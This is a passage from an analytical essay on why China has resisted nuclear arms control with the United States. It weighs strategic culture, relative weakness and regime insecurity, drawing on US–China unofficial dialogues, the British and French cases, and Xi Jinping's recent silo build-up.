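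Yet even James Johnson accepts part of the cultural explanation. He agrees with Li that Chinese strategists often do not distinguish deterrence from compellence, and says a strategic-cultural tradition of minimalism, ambiguity, flexibility and patience has strongly influenced their views.

### Differences that gain China nothing

The best defence of the cultural explanation relies on cases in which China had nothing to gain in bargaining. A Chinese official's demand that the United States cut its arsenal first serves Chinese interests, so those interests alone can explain it. If Chinese experts think differently from American ones even where it brings them no benefit, weakness and bargaining are poorer explanations.

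The word *anquan*, which covers both "security" and "safety", is a weak example. Li takes it as a sign that Chinese thinkers see accidents, disasters and attacks as one subject. But German *Sicherheit* and Russian *bezopasnost* also cover both meanings, and Germans and Russians took part in Cold War nuclear debates without apparent difficulty.

The low alert of China's nuclear forces is better evidence for strategic culture. Li explains that a higher alert would strengthen the deterrent but make an accidental launch more likely, and that the PLA's leaders have long criticised judging a weapon by its military effect alone. One might expect a weak country bargaining with a stronger one to advertise its readiness instead. But liquid-fuelled missiles in caves could hardly have stood on high alert anyway, and a party that distrusts its field commanders has its own reasons to keep warheads in storage.

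The worry about scientific breakthroughs is the strongest case. If Chinese experts had wanted only to restrain American missile defence, they could have relied on the danger to their retaliatory force, which Americans already understood. They gained nothing in negotiation by raising a second concern that, by Li's account, no dialogue took up. The Chinese government also spent money for years to address this concern through the 863 Plan. It may have wanted the economic benefits of high technology as well, and Li is reporting the concerns of his own colleagues. Still, Chinese planners seem to have believed that an undeployed technology can upset the balance, and not merely to have said so to Americans.

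That belief does not depend on how many warheads China has. If it lasts, China could match the United States in launchers, or in the security of its second strike, and its leaders could still feel exposed wherever American laboratories were ahead. An American negotiator counting missiles would meanwhile see a stable balance.

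## The explanation from weakness, as it appeared in US–China dialogue, 1999–2020

Chinese experts usually told Americans that China avoided nuclear talks because its arsenal was too small, a simpler reason than the fear of falling behind in science. They said this mostly at unofficial meetings. In *Taking Stock* (2020), Brad Roberts, who was responsible for nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon under Barack Obama, counted 22 such meetings between 2004 and 2019. Half were in Beijing and half in Hawaii, and the US Defense Department paid about $5 million for them. The participants were scholars, retired officers, and serving officials who came in a private capacity. Diplomats call this format Track 1.5 because it falls between official talks (Track 1) and academic exchanges (Track 2). Washington hoped the meetings would lead to regular official talks, but the two defence ministries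 held only one official session on nuclear issues, in April 2008.

Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, list the Chinese objections they heard as participants. The Chinese did not want nuclear weapons to be at the centre of the relationship, as they had been between Washington and Moscow. They expected the Americans to press for more openness about Chinese forces, and they saw no sense in discussing strategic stability while the two arsenals were so unequal. The last two objections depend on China being the weaker side. Any government that preferred to settle political questions before nuclear ones might raise the first, whatever the size of its arsenal.

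### Why a weaker power might refuse

A weaker power has reason to fear arms limits because they can make its inferiority permanent. In 2020 the United States had 3,800 warheads in its military stockpile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon’s 2020 China Report*, and the Pentagon put China's in the low 200s. A freeze that year would have fixed the ratio at more than fifteen to one. Halving both arsenals would have kept that ratio and halved the number of Chinese weapons likely to survive an attack, while leaving the United States with more than enough warheads to carry out such an attack.

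This objection applies to freezes and equal percentage cuts, but not to every limit. A common ceiling of 1,000 warheads would have required no cuts from China in 2020, and a limit on missile defence would have helped it. Chinese participants also repeatedly told the Americans that China would not seek parity, which makes it less obvious why a cap should trouble them. They answered that the number China needed depended on what the United States did, so China had to remain free to add weapons.

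Openness also helps the side that can strike first, because an attacker that knew how many launchers there were could tell whether it had found them all. Secrecy can give a poorer country some of the protection that richer countries get from quiet submarines.

The Americans replied that secrecy hurt China too. Santoro and Gromoll write that China's silence encouraged American policymakers to plan for the worst case, which can produce the very forces China fears. This argument has some merit, especially as the Chinese force grows and outsiders can only guess at its eventual size. But China risks more by revealing too much, which could deprive it of its ability to retaliate, than by hiding too much, which may lead to a larger American programme in ten years' time.

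Chinese participants also suspected that talks would legitimise American advantages. When Americans said they wanted strategic stability, some Chinese wondered whether they meant preserving the status quo and preventing China's rise. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general who wrote a chapter for Roberts, adds that the Chinese side worried about hidden agendas behind proposals for three-way disarmament talks with Russia. Official talks might treat American alliances, missile defences and the right to use nuclear weapons first as settled, leaving only Chinese forces to discuss.

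This is the least convincing part of the argument, because talks can also raise the weaker side's standing. The Soviet Union won American recognition as an equal through SALT. China wanted Washington to acknowledge its deterrent, and official negotiations were the most likely way to get that.

### Sixty missiles, or three hundred

A simple example shows how much openness could weaken a small force. The numbers are invented, although a few are close to real ones. Suppose a country has 60 missile launchers, each with one warhead. Its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding each launcher before attacking, and a 95 per cent chance of destroying any launcher it finds. Each launcher then has an 85.5 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.95) of being found and destroyed, and a 14.5 per cent chance of surviving. On average, 8.7 of the 60 launchers would survive, or 43.5 if the country had 300.

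If the country discloses how many launchers it has and where it bases them, the enemy's chance of finding each one rises to 98 per cent, and only 6.9 per cent of them survive. The enemy also has 44 interceptors and fires four at each incoming warhead, so it can engage 11 warheads.

| Launchers | Chance of finding each | Average survivors | Average survivors beyond the 11 that the defence can engage |
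|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 8.7 | none |
| 60 | 98% | 4.1 | none |
| 300 | 90% | 43.5 | 32.5 |
| 300 | 98% | 20.7 | 9.7 |

With 60 launchers, the defence can engage every warhead that survives in an average case, even without disclosure. With 300, disclosure cuts the number of warheads that get past the defence by about 70 per cent, but nearly ten still do. Only the larger force can therefore be open and still expect some warheads to get through. The power-asymmetry explanation depends on this difference to predict that China will become more open as its force grows.

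Averages do not show the most important effect on the small force. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others, there is about a 15 per cent chance that 12 or more of the 60 survive, which would be too many for the defence to engage. After disclosure that chance falls below one in a thousand. An attacker might well be deterred by a 15 per cent risk of losing a city, but not by the smaller risk. In practice the launchers' fates would not be independent, because a single intelligence failure could spare a whole brigade, so the real risk to the attacker would probably be higher in both cases.

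McNamara's argument is less reassuring for a weak country. He assumed that adding a warhead was cheaper than adding the interceptors to stop it. In this example, the country must build about seven launchers to have one more survive, or more than fourteen after disclosure, while the enemy needs only four more interceptors. If the country could instead hide its 60 launchers so well that the enemy found only 30 per cent of them, about 43 would survive, as many as from 300 launchers that are easy to find.

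Li Bin and Wu Riqiang, both now at Tsinghua University, reason in much the same way in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (2024). They also assume four interceptors for each warhead, and calculate that even 64 interceptors could engage only 16 warheads, which they think could still threaten a force reduced by a first strike. They add that changing either country's arsenal by half would do little for the survivability of Chinese weapons, so American intelligence matters more than the number of American warheads. In the example, the share of weapons that survives is indeed 14.5 per cent for a force of any size. But the number that survives rises in proportion to the force, and overwhelming a defence depends on that number.

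A force of 60 is close to what China had a decade ago. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021) cites Pentagon estimates of roughly 60 Chinese intercontinental missiles in 2011, some of them of relatively short range, and 100 in 2020. The 44 interceptors match the lower American figure that Li and Wu cite. The probabilities are guesses, and the example leaves out submarines, decoys, missiles with several warheads and the possibility that the interceptors would miss.

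### Wu Riqiang's calculations

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled nuclear exchanges between China and the Soviet Union in 1984, and between China and the United States in 2000 and 2010. He concluded that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured". Since Chinese leaders nonetheless seemed content with their deterrent, he inferred that they required very little of it.

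Wu had earlier suggested that so little might be enough because China relies on "first strike uncertainty", which means that an enemy cannot be confident of destroying every Chinese weapon (Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*). The 15 per cent chance in the example is this kind of uncertainty. Wu recognised that it has to be high enough to work, since the Soviet Union threatened China in 1969 even though China had nuclear weapons. He judged that Washington and Moscow began to credit China with some power to retaliate only after it deployed the DF-3 missile in the 1970s, and that Chinese leaders themselves were not confident until the mid-1980s. *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* attributes Soviet restraint in 1969 to the prospect of an endless guerrilla war in China, not to Chinese nuclear weapons.

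According to the summary of his talk at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2019), Wu said Chinese leaders accepted the risk because they relied on the taboo against nuclear use and put political control of the weapons ahead of the weapons' survival. He also thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity.

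Wu's results partly support the explanation from weakness. They show that China's fears about missile defence and disclosure had a sound technical basis and were not just a bargaining position. A country whose ability to retaliate is far from assured has good reason to hide the size of its arsenal.

But they also raise a problem for the explanation. If Chinese leaders were satisfied with a deterrent that looked inadequate by Western standards, their sense of security did not depend closely on the balance of forces, and it is hard to say what change in that balance would make them feel secure enough to accept limits. An outsider could calculate that China had a secure second strike without knowing whether its leaders agreed or thought it mattered.

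### Stability between unequal powers

Chinese specialists objected to the American concept of stability, but they also worked out a version of it that suited a weaker country. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, a 2023 study by Kaufman and Waidelich for the American research organisation CNA, examines Chinese military and civilian texts, mainly from 2017 to 2022. The texts were chosen to show a range of views, not as a representative sample.

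Most of the writers used the narrow Western definition of strategic stability and drew heavily on Western theorists. Santoro and Gromoll, by contrast, heard Chinese participants describe strategic stability as a matter of the whole US–China relationship. The audience may explain the difference, since a specialist writing in a Chinese journal is not addressing Americans, with whom a broad definition would be useful. The difference may also reflect the sample, in which military researchers and security scholars were prominent.

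The writers described the relationship between China and the United States as one of "asymmetric strategic stability", in which two countries are vulnerable to each other although their arsenals differ greatly in size. The smaller country, which Chinese writers call a "medium" nuclear power, needs enough weapons that can survive an attack and inflict sufficient punishment, but it does not need parity with the "great" powers. The writers distinguish mutual vulnerability from mutually assured destruction, which some of them think is possible only between countries with massive arsenals.

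According to this argument, the stronger country must not build missile defences or precise conventional weapons that could disarm the weaker one, because vulnerability would no longer be mutual. If it does, the weaker country has to improve its own forces to keep up, and an arms race follows. As outside observers, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) described the same pressure in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*. They thought that new American capabilities might lead China to expand its force, or to abandon its strategy for one that relied on launching early or using nuclear weapons first.

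These views are consistent with Schelling's argument that a country should want its rival's weapons to be safe from attack. The phrase "asymmetric strategic stability" is rare in Western writing, but the idea that a small force can deter a large one is common. In effect, Chinese specialists accepted the Western concept and emphasized the limits it places on the stronger side.

Chinese experts were less exact about how large an arsenal asymmetric stability requires of China. Kaufman and Waidelich found significant debate on the question and no agreed figure. Many writers thought that conventional, space and cyber weapons now also affected the balance, so China could regard its deterrent as inadequate even if the United States built no more nuclear weapons. Without agreement on how many weapons would assure retaliation, China could use the concept to justify a modest increase or a very large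 one. Americans have reason to object, although their own standard for how many weapons were enough was just as flexible for most of the Cold War.

Despite China's reputation for secrecy, some Chinese specialists evidently accept the American case for openness in theory, whatever they think China can safely disclose in practice. Zou Zhibo and Liu Wei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote in 2019 that arms race stability requires arms development to be "limited and transparent".

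### Washington's half of the disagreement

The Chinese concept of nuclear stability rests on mutual vulnerability, which the United States has never officially accepted with China. In the dialogues, senior Americans with long arms control experience told their counterparts that mutual vulnerability was already an "objective fact", but that no president could say so publicly because Congress, voters and allies such as Japan would object. At most, Washington could speak of maintaining "strategic stability" with China. The Chinese took this as a tacit admission and kept asking for an explicit one.

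The Obama administration could have said in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, whether the United States would accept growing vulnerability to Chinese retaliation or try to keep the ability to destroy most of China's force. According to Glaser and Fetter (2016), the review took no clear position. They quote a Chinese reaction that if Washington could not answer so simple a question, "something must be seriously wrong in the relationship". Talmadge (2019), in *The US-China Nuclear Relationship*, wrote that Chinese efforts to protect a relatively small arsenal were causing anxiety in Washington, which had long resisted acknowledging mutual vulnerability. By then, Santoro and Gromoll say, the Trump administration had dropped the term strategic stability.

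Glaser and Fetter's figures suggest that whether the United States was vulnerable to China depended on the standard used. In the 1960s McNamara defined assured destruction as the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Later research that counted deaths from fire suggested that forty one-megaton weapons could kill 20 per cent of Americans. In 2015 China had about 45 missiles able to reach American cities, with the destructive power of 45 to 90 such weapons. If the United States could halve that retaliation, as Glaser and Fetter judged it well able to do, China would fall short of McNamara's standard. The United States would still be vulnerable in the ordinary sense, because it might lose ten or twenty cities.

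The United States would keep the ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack partly to reassure its allies. If China could devastate the United States in return, Japan might doubt that Washington would risk nuclear war on its behalf. A president who could reduce the damage would be more credible, would have a stronger bargaining position in a crisis, and might save many lives if deterrence failed. Glaser and Fetter nevertheless concluded that the United States should stop trying to preserve this ability. They expected mobile missiles to erode it, thought that American and allied conventional forces could deter a large Chinese attack, and warned that China might use some of its nuclear weapons early if it feared losing them.

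Their argument depends on whether the United States can keep its advantage at a tolerable cost, and the answer was less clear in 2016 than it had been against the Soviet Union. With fewer than 50 Chinese missiles to find, an American planner could reasonably think damage limitation feasible. The imbalance therefore gave Washington a reason to withhold the acknowledgement China wanted from talks, as well as giving China a reason to avoid them.

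American missile defence made the refusal more alarming to China. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. China had never been a party to the treaty but had benefited from it, because it prohibited both superpowers from building a nationwide missile defence. As amended in 1974, the treaty allowed each side 100 interceptors at one site, more than twice the 44 in the American system two decades after the withdrawal, so numbers alone do not explain China's concern. The withdrawal also removed the limit itself, along with the rules on where interceptors and radars could go.

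Chinese fear of American missile defence predated the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Saunders (2021) traces Chinese planning against missile defence to American research in the 1980s, after which PLA strategists began to count the warheads that would survive a first strike and penetrate the defences. Li and Wu date the pressure from a national American system to the late 1990s. The withdrawal did not bring a rapid Chinese build-up either, and the missile force was still growing slowly a decade later. Its clearest effect was on American credibility. When American participants said that missile defence was aimed at North Korea and Iran, the Chinese could reply that American intentions had changed before. One PLA participant, responding to assurances about missile defence in East Asia, told the Americans, "We are not idiots". Santoro and Gromoll themselves cite the treaty as a reason for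 Chinese suspicion.

The dispute over THAAD, a missile defence system that the United States agreed in 2016 to deploy in South Korea, shows how the two sides could talk past each other. Americans explained that THAAD's technical limits prevented it from threatening China's deterrent. Li and Wu's concern is the radar. A Chinese missile bound for the United States would carry lightweight decoys to confuse the defence. These need to resemble real warheads only from the front, where American radars normally see them. A radar in South Korea would see them from behind and might distinguish them from the warheads. China could disguise the backs as well, at extra cost. THAAD could therefore weaken Chinese retaliation even if it never fired an interceptor at a Chinese missile.

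Li and Wu describe similar contests at sea and on land. China builds quieter submarines, and the United States places sensors in the straits they must cross. In response to China's truck-mounted missiles, the United States is working on radar satellites that could track moving vehicles through cloud. By 2024 the satellite programme had not succeeded, and the submarines were improving. But each American programme, if it worked, would raise the chance of finding a Chinese weapon, the most important number in the example.

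### What fifteen years of unofficial talks achieved

The dialogues brought Chinese and American experts closer. They took four or five years to reach a common understanding of basic terms, because the word "deterrence" alarmed the Chinese at first. Yao recalls that attendance in Beijing grew from fewer than 30 people in 2004 to more than 80, and that officers of the Second Artillery, China's missile force, joined from 2009, initially in the back row. Chinese participants began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. They revealed that Beijing had held a wide-ranging debate on whether to keep its promise of no first use if conventional attacks were destroying its nuclear weapons, and had kept it. In the last rounds they became more receptive to the American meaning of strategic stability, while the Trump administration was abandoning it.

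The Chinese government did not follow its experts. Yao's account of the official talks begins in 2006, when Bush proposed to Hu Jintao that the commander of the Second Artillery visit his American counterpart. The 2008 session at the Pentagon was partly a response to repeated American requests. The two sides agreed to meet again, but the follow-up was postponed after the United States decided to sell arms to Taiwan, and the plan for the two commanders to meet was never revived. When Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in California in 2013, many Chinese participants in the dialogue said they would recommend official talks, but Beijing declined. In 2016 Americans were warning that patience was running out, and one Chinese participant said Beijing "was not listening to us".

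If weakness were the whole reason, the Chinese government's resistance to official talks should have eased as its second-strike forces became more secure. From the early 2010s Chinese delegations expressed growing confidence that these forces would survive, and Chinese experts became more open to official talks, but the government did not. It might have had a stricter standard of security than the experts, and Wu's calculations for 2010 would support such caution. However, the experts knew those calculations, so one would expect them to be more cautious than the government.

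Some refusals are still harder to attribute to weakness. China passed up an invitation to comment on the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review while the Americans were writing it, and later declined an official briefing on it. It also declined an official technical briefing on THAAD. Attending these briefings would have revealed nothing about China's own missiles. When the Americans gave a THAAD briefing at an unofficial meeting, the Chinese asked detailed questions, so they wanted the information. Perhaps they feared that accepting an official briefing would look like accepting the deployment, or would start the official channel they were trying to avoid. Either motive has more to do with politics and status than with survivability.

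Political quarrels also disrupted unofficial talks much less than official ones. Santoro and Gromoll report that the Chinese side rarely cancelled or postponed a round of unofficial talks before 2018, even after arms sales to Taiwan. One such sale ended the official talks. This difference suggests that Beijing regarded official talks as a political favour, since a government that saw nuclear talks purely as a military risk would have had no reason to treat the two channels so differently.

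The United States also cut contacts. It ended exchanges between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories in 1998, after allegations of technology theft, and stopped funding the Track 1.5 dialogue after China failed to host the Beijing rounds of 2018 and 2019. By 2022 Santoro was less satisfied with the dialogues. In the Chinese-language paper *二轨和1.5轨中美战略核对话* ("Track 2 and Track 1.5 US-China strategic nuclear dialogues"), he wrote that for a long time the two sides had mainly set out their positions and seldom discussed what to do about risks. The meetings did teach specialists to understand each other, but they had no means of changing either government's position.

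### Britain and France

The cases of Britain and France help separate the effects of weakness from those of culture and regime. During the Cold War each had a few hundred nuclear weapons and faced a Soviet Union with thousands. Both were democracies and understood deterrence much as Americans did. CSIS's *European Trilateral Track 2 Nuclear Dialogues* describes Britain, France and the United States as holding common values and principles on nuclear matters.

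Britain and France nevertheless refused to be counted in agreements between the superpowers. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to reduce his intermediate-range missiles in Europe to 162, the number of British and French missiles. London and Paris rejected the comparison, saying that their forces were independent, meant as a last resort, and already as small as they could be. Gorbachev proposed direct nuclear talks with each of them in 1985, and both declined. In 1986 Moscow dropped its demand to count their missiles, and the INF Treaty left both forces out.

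In September 1983, François Mitterrand told the United Nations that France would consider joining negotiations once the superpowers had greatly reduced their arsenals, the imbalance in conventional forces in Europe had narrowed, and the competition in anti-missile, anti-submarine and anti-satellite weapons had stopped. British ministers said they would review their position if the superpowers made very substantial cuts and Soviet defences did not improve significantly. These conditions closely resemble the ones Huang Hua had presented a year before Mitterrand spoke. France and China had no strategic tradition in common, but both insisted that the superpowers reduce their arsenals first.

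Britain also reacted to missile defence much as China did later. The Soviet Union had 64 interceptors around Moscow, and in the 1970s Britain secretly spent about £1 billion to make sure it could still destroy the city. The money went to Chevaline, a system of decoys and hardened warheads for its submarine missiles. Britain regarded 64 interceptors as a serious threat to its small force, so Beijing's worry about 44 American ones is hardly a sign of Chinese exceptionalism.

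France was no keener than China on treaties. It refused the test ban of 1963, tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, the same year as China. Britain helped negotiate both treaties. It relied on American technology and had less to gain from further atmospheric tests. Even among weak powers with similar ideas, the response to a treaty depended on what they would have to give up.

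China compares less favourably on openness. France has said it has fewer than 300 warheads, and Britain published ceilings for years, although it stopped disclosing some of its numbers in 2021. Both could do this safely because their main weapons were on submarines that an enemy could not find. Knowing that Britain has four missile submarines does not help anyone locate the one on patrol. China's force was mostly on land, and its submarines were noisy. Li and Wu cite a 2009 American naval intelligence chart on which China's newer missile submarine is louder than a Soviet one from the Cold War. If weakness explains China's secrecy, Beijing should become more willing to publish totals as its submarines become harder to find, even if it never discloses where its missiles are.

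Britain and France did accept agreements that required little of them. In 1976 France signed one with the Soviet Union on preventing accidental nuclear war, and Britain did the same in 1977. China made a similar agreement with Russia in 2009, when the two agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, although Russia had many times more nuclear weapons. China has not made a comparable agreement with the United States. Russia and the United States differed as partners mainly in their political relations with China, so weakness does not explain why China made such an agreement with one and not the other.

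Unlike China, Britain and France were allies of the United States, which had developed the Western concept of stability and whose weapons helped protect them. They could use American vocabulary without seeming to give way to a rival. China would be accepting the concept from the country it most feared, as the Soviet Union did. The European cases show that a weak country can share the concept while refusing limits, but not that it would readily take the concept from its enemy.

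China's weakness makes its refusal of limits look ordinary. Even a Chinese government that shared Western views of deterrence would probably have declined to be counted with the superpowers in 2010, and would have asked them to cut their arsenals first and restrain their missile defences. American officials who took this position as evidence that China did not understand stability were mistaken, because by then many Chinese specialists understood the concept well enough to use it in arguments against them.

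Something besides weakness must explain why China refused the concept, or refused even to discuss it officially. Weakness did not stop Britain and France from adopting the concept or Chinese specialists from writing about it, and it did not require Beijing to turn down briefings. As China grows, its position on arms limits and its understanding of stability could therefore change separately. It might one day accept a cap because it has enough weapons, while its leaders still use "strategic stability" to mean American acceptance of their rule. Or it might come to share the Western concept but still refuse to have its weapons counted under arms limits, as France did.

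## Xi Jinping's nuclear build-up and the explanation from regime insecurity

For fifteen years Chinese experts told Americans that China's arsenal was too small to be worth discussing. The arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020, so if weakness fully explained China's reluctance to discuss it, one would expect that reluctance to have begun to fade. Tong Zhao's 2024 report makes the fullest case for a different explanation. Zhao argues that Xi Jinping enlarged the arsenal mainly to make the United States accept China's political system, and that Xi will not treat nuclear risk as a separate subject until the United States does so.

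### How far the arsenal has grown

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so most public figures come from the Pentagon's annual report to Congress. The table gives the Pentagon's estimates and projections as reported in *Pentagon Warns of Chinese Nuclear Development* (Masterson and Bugos, 2020) and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

| Pentagon report | Estimated Chinese warheads | Projection |
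|---|---|---|
| 2020 | low 200s | at least double within a decade |
| 2021 | – | 700 by 2027, up to 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | more than 400 | about 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | more than 500 | more than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | more than 600 | more than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | low 600s through 2024 | more than 1,000 by 2030 |

People still quote the Pentagon's forecast of 1,500 Chinese warheads, but the Pentagon has not repeated it since 2022. The forecast seems to have assumed that the growth of 2019–2023 would continue at the same rate, and growth has since slowed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), China had been adding an estimated 100 warheads a year since 2020, but the latest Pentagon report found a lower rate of production. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, put China at about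 600 warheads in January 2025 and 620 a year later. At 20 new warheads a year, China would have about 700 in January 2030, and at 100 a year about 1,020. The Pentagon's forecast for 2030 therefore depends on a return to the earlier pace. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads. The Pentagon thinks China will need new plutonium this decade to keep expanding its arsenal, and suspects that two breeder reactors, which Beijing describes as civilian, will supply it.

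American forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it thought China might have more than 460 by 2020, about twice the number the Pentagon reported that year. The Pentagon's forecast in 2020 was too low. The Federation of American Scientists calculated at the time that it implied fewer than 500 warheads by 2030, and by the Pentagon's count China passed 500 in 2023.

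The main estimates are also less independent than they look. Kristensen and Korda work on both the SIPRI figures and the widely quoted ones in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They cannot reproduce the Pentagon's total from the missiles and launchers visible to outsiders, and they reach 620 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos. Without those warheads, their estimate would be about 460.

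China began digging missile silos in its northern deserts in March 2020, and foreign researchers found them on commercial satellite images in 2021. It built 120 near Yumen, 110 near Hami and 90 near Yulin, and is building another 30 further south for older, liquid-fuelled missiles. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably put missiles in more than 100 of the 320 desert silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and saw no loading on that scale, though it may have happened when no satellite was overhead.

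In January 2026 SIPRI counted 5,042 American and 5,420 Russian warheads against China's 620. The American and Russian totals each include more than 1,000 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The United States has around 3,700 usable warheads, according to Federation of American Scientists figures cited by Breaking Defense (2025). Its lead over China in usable warheads has fallen from more than fifteen to one in 2020 to about six to one. SIPRI estimates that China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but many of them may be empty, and the count leaves out submarines and bombers, where the United States is far ahead.

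### Zhao's case against a technical explanation

Many specialists in both countries think China is responding to American missile defences, accurate conventional missiles and better surveillance. Zhao agrees that these have shaped Chinese planning for decades but gives four reasons to doubt that they caused the recent build-up.

The pace of the build-up is one reason to doubt that American programmes caused it, since those programmes improved gradually and fairly openly. China did not rush to build after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002, so it is odd that smaller American steps should have led it to dig three silo fields at once. In the past it had introduced new missiles a few at a time and improved them as it went. This argument assumes that China could have responded earlier. In 1983, however, it had a handful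 of intercontinental missiles and very little money, and a government may wait years until it can afford to act on a grievance.

Zhao also thinks silos are a poor answer to missile defence, and that better decoys, manoeuvrable missiles or launches from directions that American radars do not cover would be more cost-effective. Russia, which worries about the same interceptors, mostly chose new kinds of delivery system. Zhao concedes that silos help against a disarming first strike, but he gives this too little weight. An attacker who assigned two warheads to each of the 320 silos would use 640, more than 40 per cent of the 1,550 that New START let the United States deploy, and would have to do so even if many silos were empty. The fields also lie beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. Fear of a first strike could well explain both the number of silos and their location.

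Zhao's third reason is that the build-up surprised Chinese experts. Shortly before the silos became publicly known, senior specialists, some of them military, were arguing that China's deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvement. In private, many still cannot explain the build-up's military purpose. Their confusion is good evidence that the decision came from above them, but weaker evidence that the people who made it had no military reason, since by his own account they had stopped telling the experts very much.

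Finally, Chinese state media said the silos were windmills, and officials later denied any large expansion. Zhao argues that if American weapons were the cause, Beijing had every reason to say so to put pressure on Washington. But Chinese governments had hidden the size of the force for half a century for sound military reasons, and the middle of building silos is a bad time to start being open. Elsewhere in the report, Zhao suggests that Beijing denied the build-up to deflect pressure and gain time. Chinese officials have not become more forthcoming since. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*, a defence ministry spokesman said in December 2024 that China's nuclear weapons safeguard its "strategic security", and accused the United States of inventing false narratives.

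The pace of construction and the experts' surprise are the strongest of these points. They make it likely that Xi's own beliefs mattered a great deal, but they do not show what he believes.

### What Xi wants the weapons for

Zhao's explanation centers on the phrase "strategic counterbalance". In 2012 Xi told officers of the missile force that nuclear weapons had a constant role in political, diplomatic and military struggles, in that order, according to Sun Mingfu, a professor at the force's command college. Xi also praised Russia for putting its nuclear forces first even when it had to "tighten its belt". In December 2015 he made the missile troops a full service, the Rocket Force, and told them to strengthen their capabilities for counterbalance. His language then became more urgent. The party called for a "high-level" strategic deterrent in 2020, Xi told the military to speed up work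 on it in March 2021, and in October 2022 he announced that China would build a "powerful" strategic deterrent.

Chinese military textbooks help explain the phrase. One distinguishes deterrence during a war from "static" deterrence in peacetime, when a country uses its overall strength, especially its strategic weapons, to keep a long-term balance with an enemy. In this view, a large arsenal deters an enemy even if no one threatens to fire it.

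Xi believed early on that the United States would resist China more fiercely as the gap in power closed. He thought a more impressive arsenal would persuade Washington that it could not stop China's rise and should accept it. As relations worsened, Beijing saw American criticism over Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and later American export controls, as attempts to hold China back and perhaps to bring down the party. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned the leadership that the international environment was the worst since the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Zhao thinks Xi's policies helped bring about the hostility Xi had predicted, because tighter control at home and more forceful conduct abroad alarmed Western governments.

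Zhao acknowledges that the explanation is weakest in linking more warheads to political acceptance. He finds no senior official who has explained how one would lead to the other, and few signs that Chinese experts have examined the question. A larger arsenal may make Washington more careful about Taiwan. If Beijing raises the risk of war there, an American president may send fewer officials to the island. It is much harder to see how another 500 warheads would end controls on the sale of computer chips or criticism of Chinese prisons. Soviet nuclear weapons did not prevent the economic sanctions and political pressure that contributed to the Soviet collapse.

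Chinese leaders held a version of this belief long before Xi. Mao carried out the first nuclear test in 1964 instead of waiting until his scientists were closer to a usable weapon. Waiting would have shortened the period in which an enemy knew about the programme but had little to fear from it. He went ahead because he thought the main purpose of nuclear weapons was to "scare people". Deng said in 1988 that China would not have had its international standing without them. Both men thought a small arsenal was enough for this purpose, but Xi evidently does not.

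Zhao thinks the choice of silos also suggests haste. Submarines and mobile launchers are easier to hide, but China can dig silos much faster than it can build submarines. American intelligence reports in 2024 described missiles filled with water and silo lids that would not open properly. Corruption is the usual explanation, but pressure on officers to meet a deadline set by Xi might also have caused these defects.

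### Fewer experts, and officers nobody trusts

Under Deng, Jiang and Hu, nuclear scientists and civilian specialists had some access to leaders and generally argued for restraint. Zhao describes how that stopped under Xi. When officials debated the new silos, some senior civilian experts shared the standard Western worry that fixed missiles carrying several warheads each would be bad for stability. The military's view prevailed, and the doubters fell silent because Xi had made his preference known. Zhao compares this to China's "zero COVID" policy, whose harms public health experts understood but could not discuss. Secrecy became so tight that some Chinese security specialists dismissed the satellite images of the silos as Western disinformation.

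Leveringhaus, in *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements*, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 but also gave more ordinary reasons. Senior specialists were retiring, the pandemic had kept them from travelling, and universities had reorganised the teaching of international relations under closer party supervision. She also describes how the party has raised the domestic prestige of nuclear weapons by commemorating the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programme, which produced the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and China's first satellite between 1964 and 1970. This publicity makes the weapons part of the party's claim to have made China strong, so a cap on them is harder to defend at home. But she cautions against assuming that younger, more politicised experts will favour larger forces or oppose arms control.

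The sidelining of the experts matters for convergence because they were the Chinese who shared the Western concept. Evangelista argued that in the Soviet Union a shared concept spread through specialists whose leaders listened to them. China had more such specialists in 2010 than it has now, when its arsenal is three times as large.

Fear for party control also affects how China handles its weapons, in a way American planners should welcome. In July 2023 Xi replaced the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force with men from the navy and the air force. Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make it unlikely that Xi would give the force warheads in normal times. SIPRI estimates that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads with its operational forces and keeps nearly all the others in storage. An insecure leadership may therefore build many weapons but keep them away from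 its own officers. The same insecurity could be dangerous in a war. The Pentagon judged in 2024 that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the party's survival.

### Why Beijing will not separate the missiles from the politics

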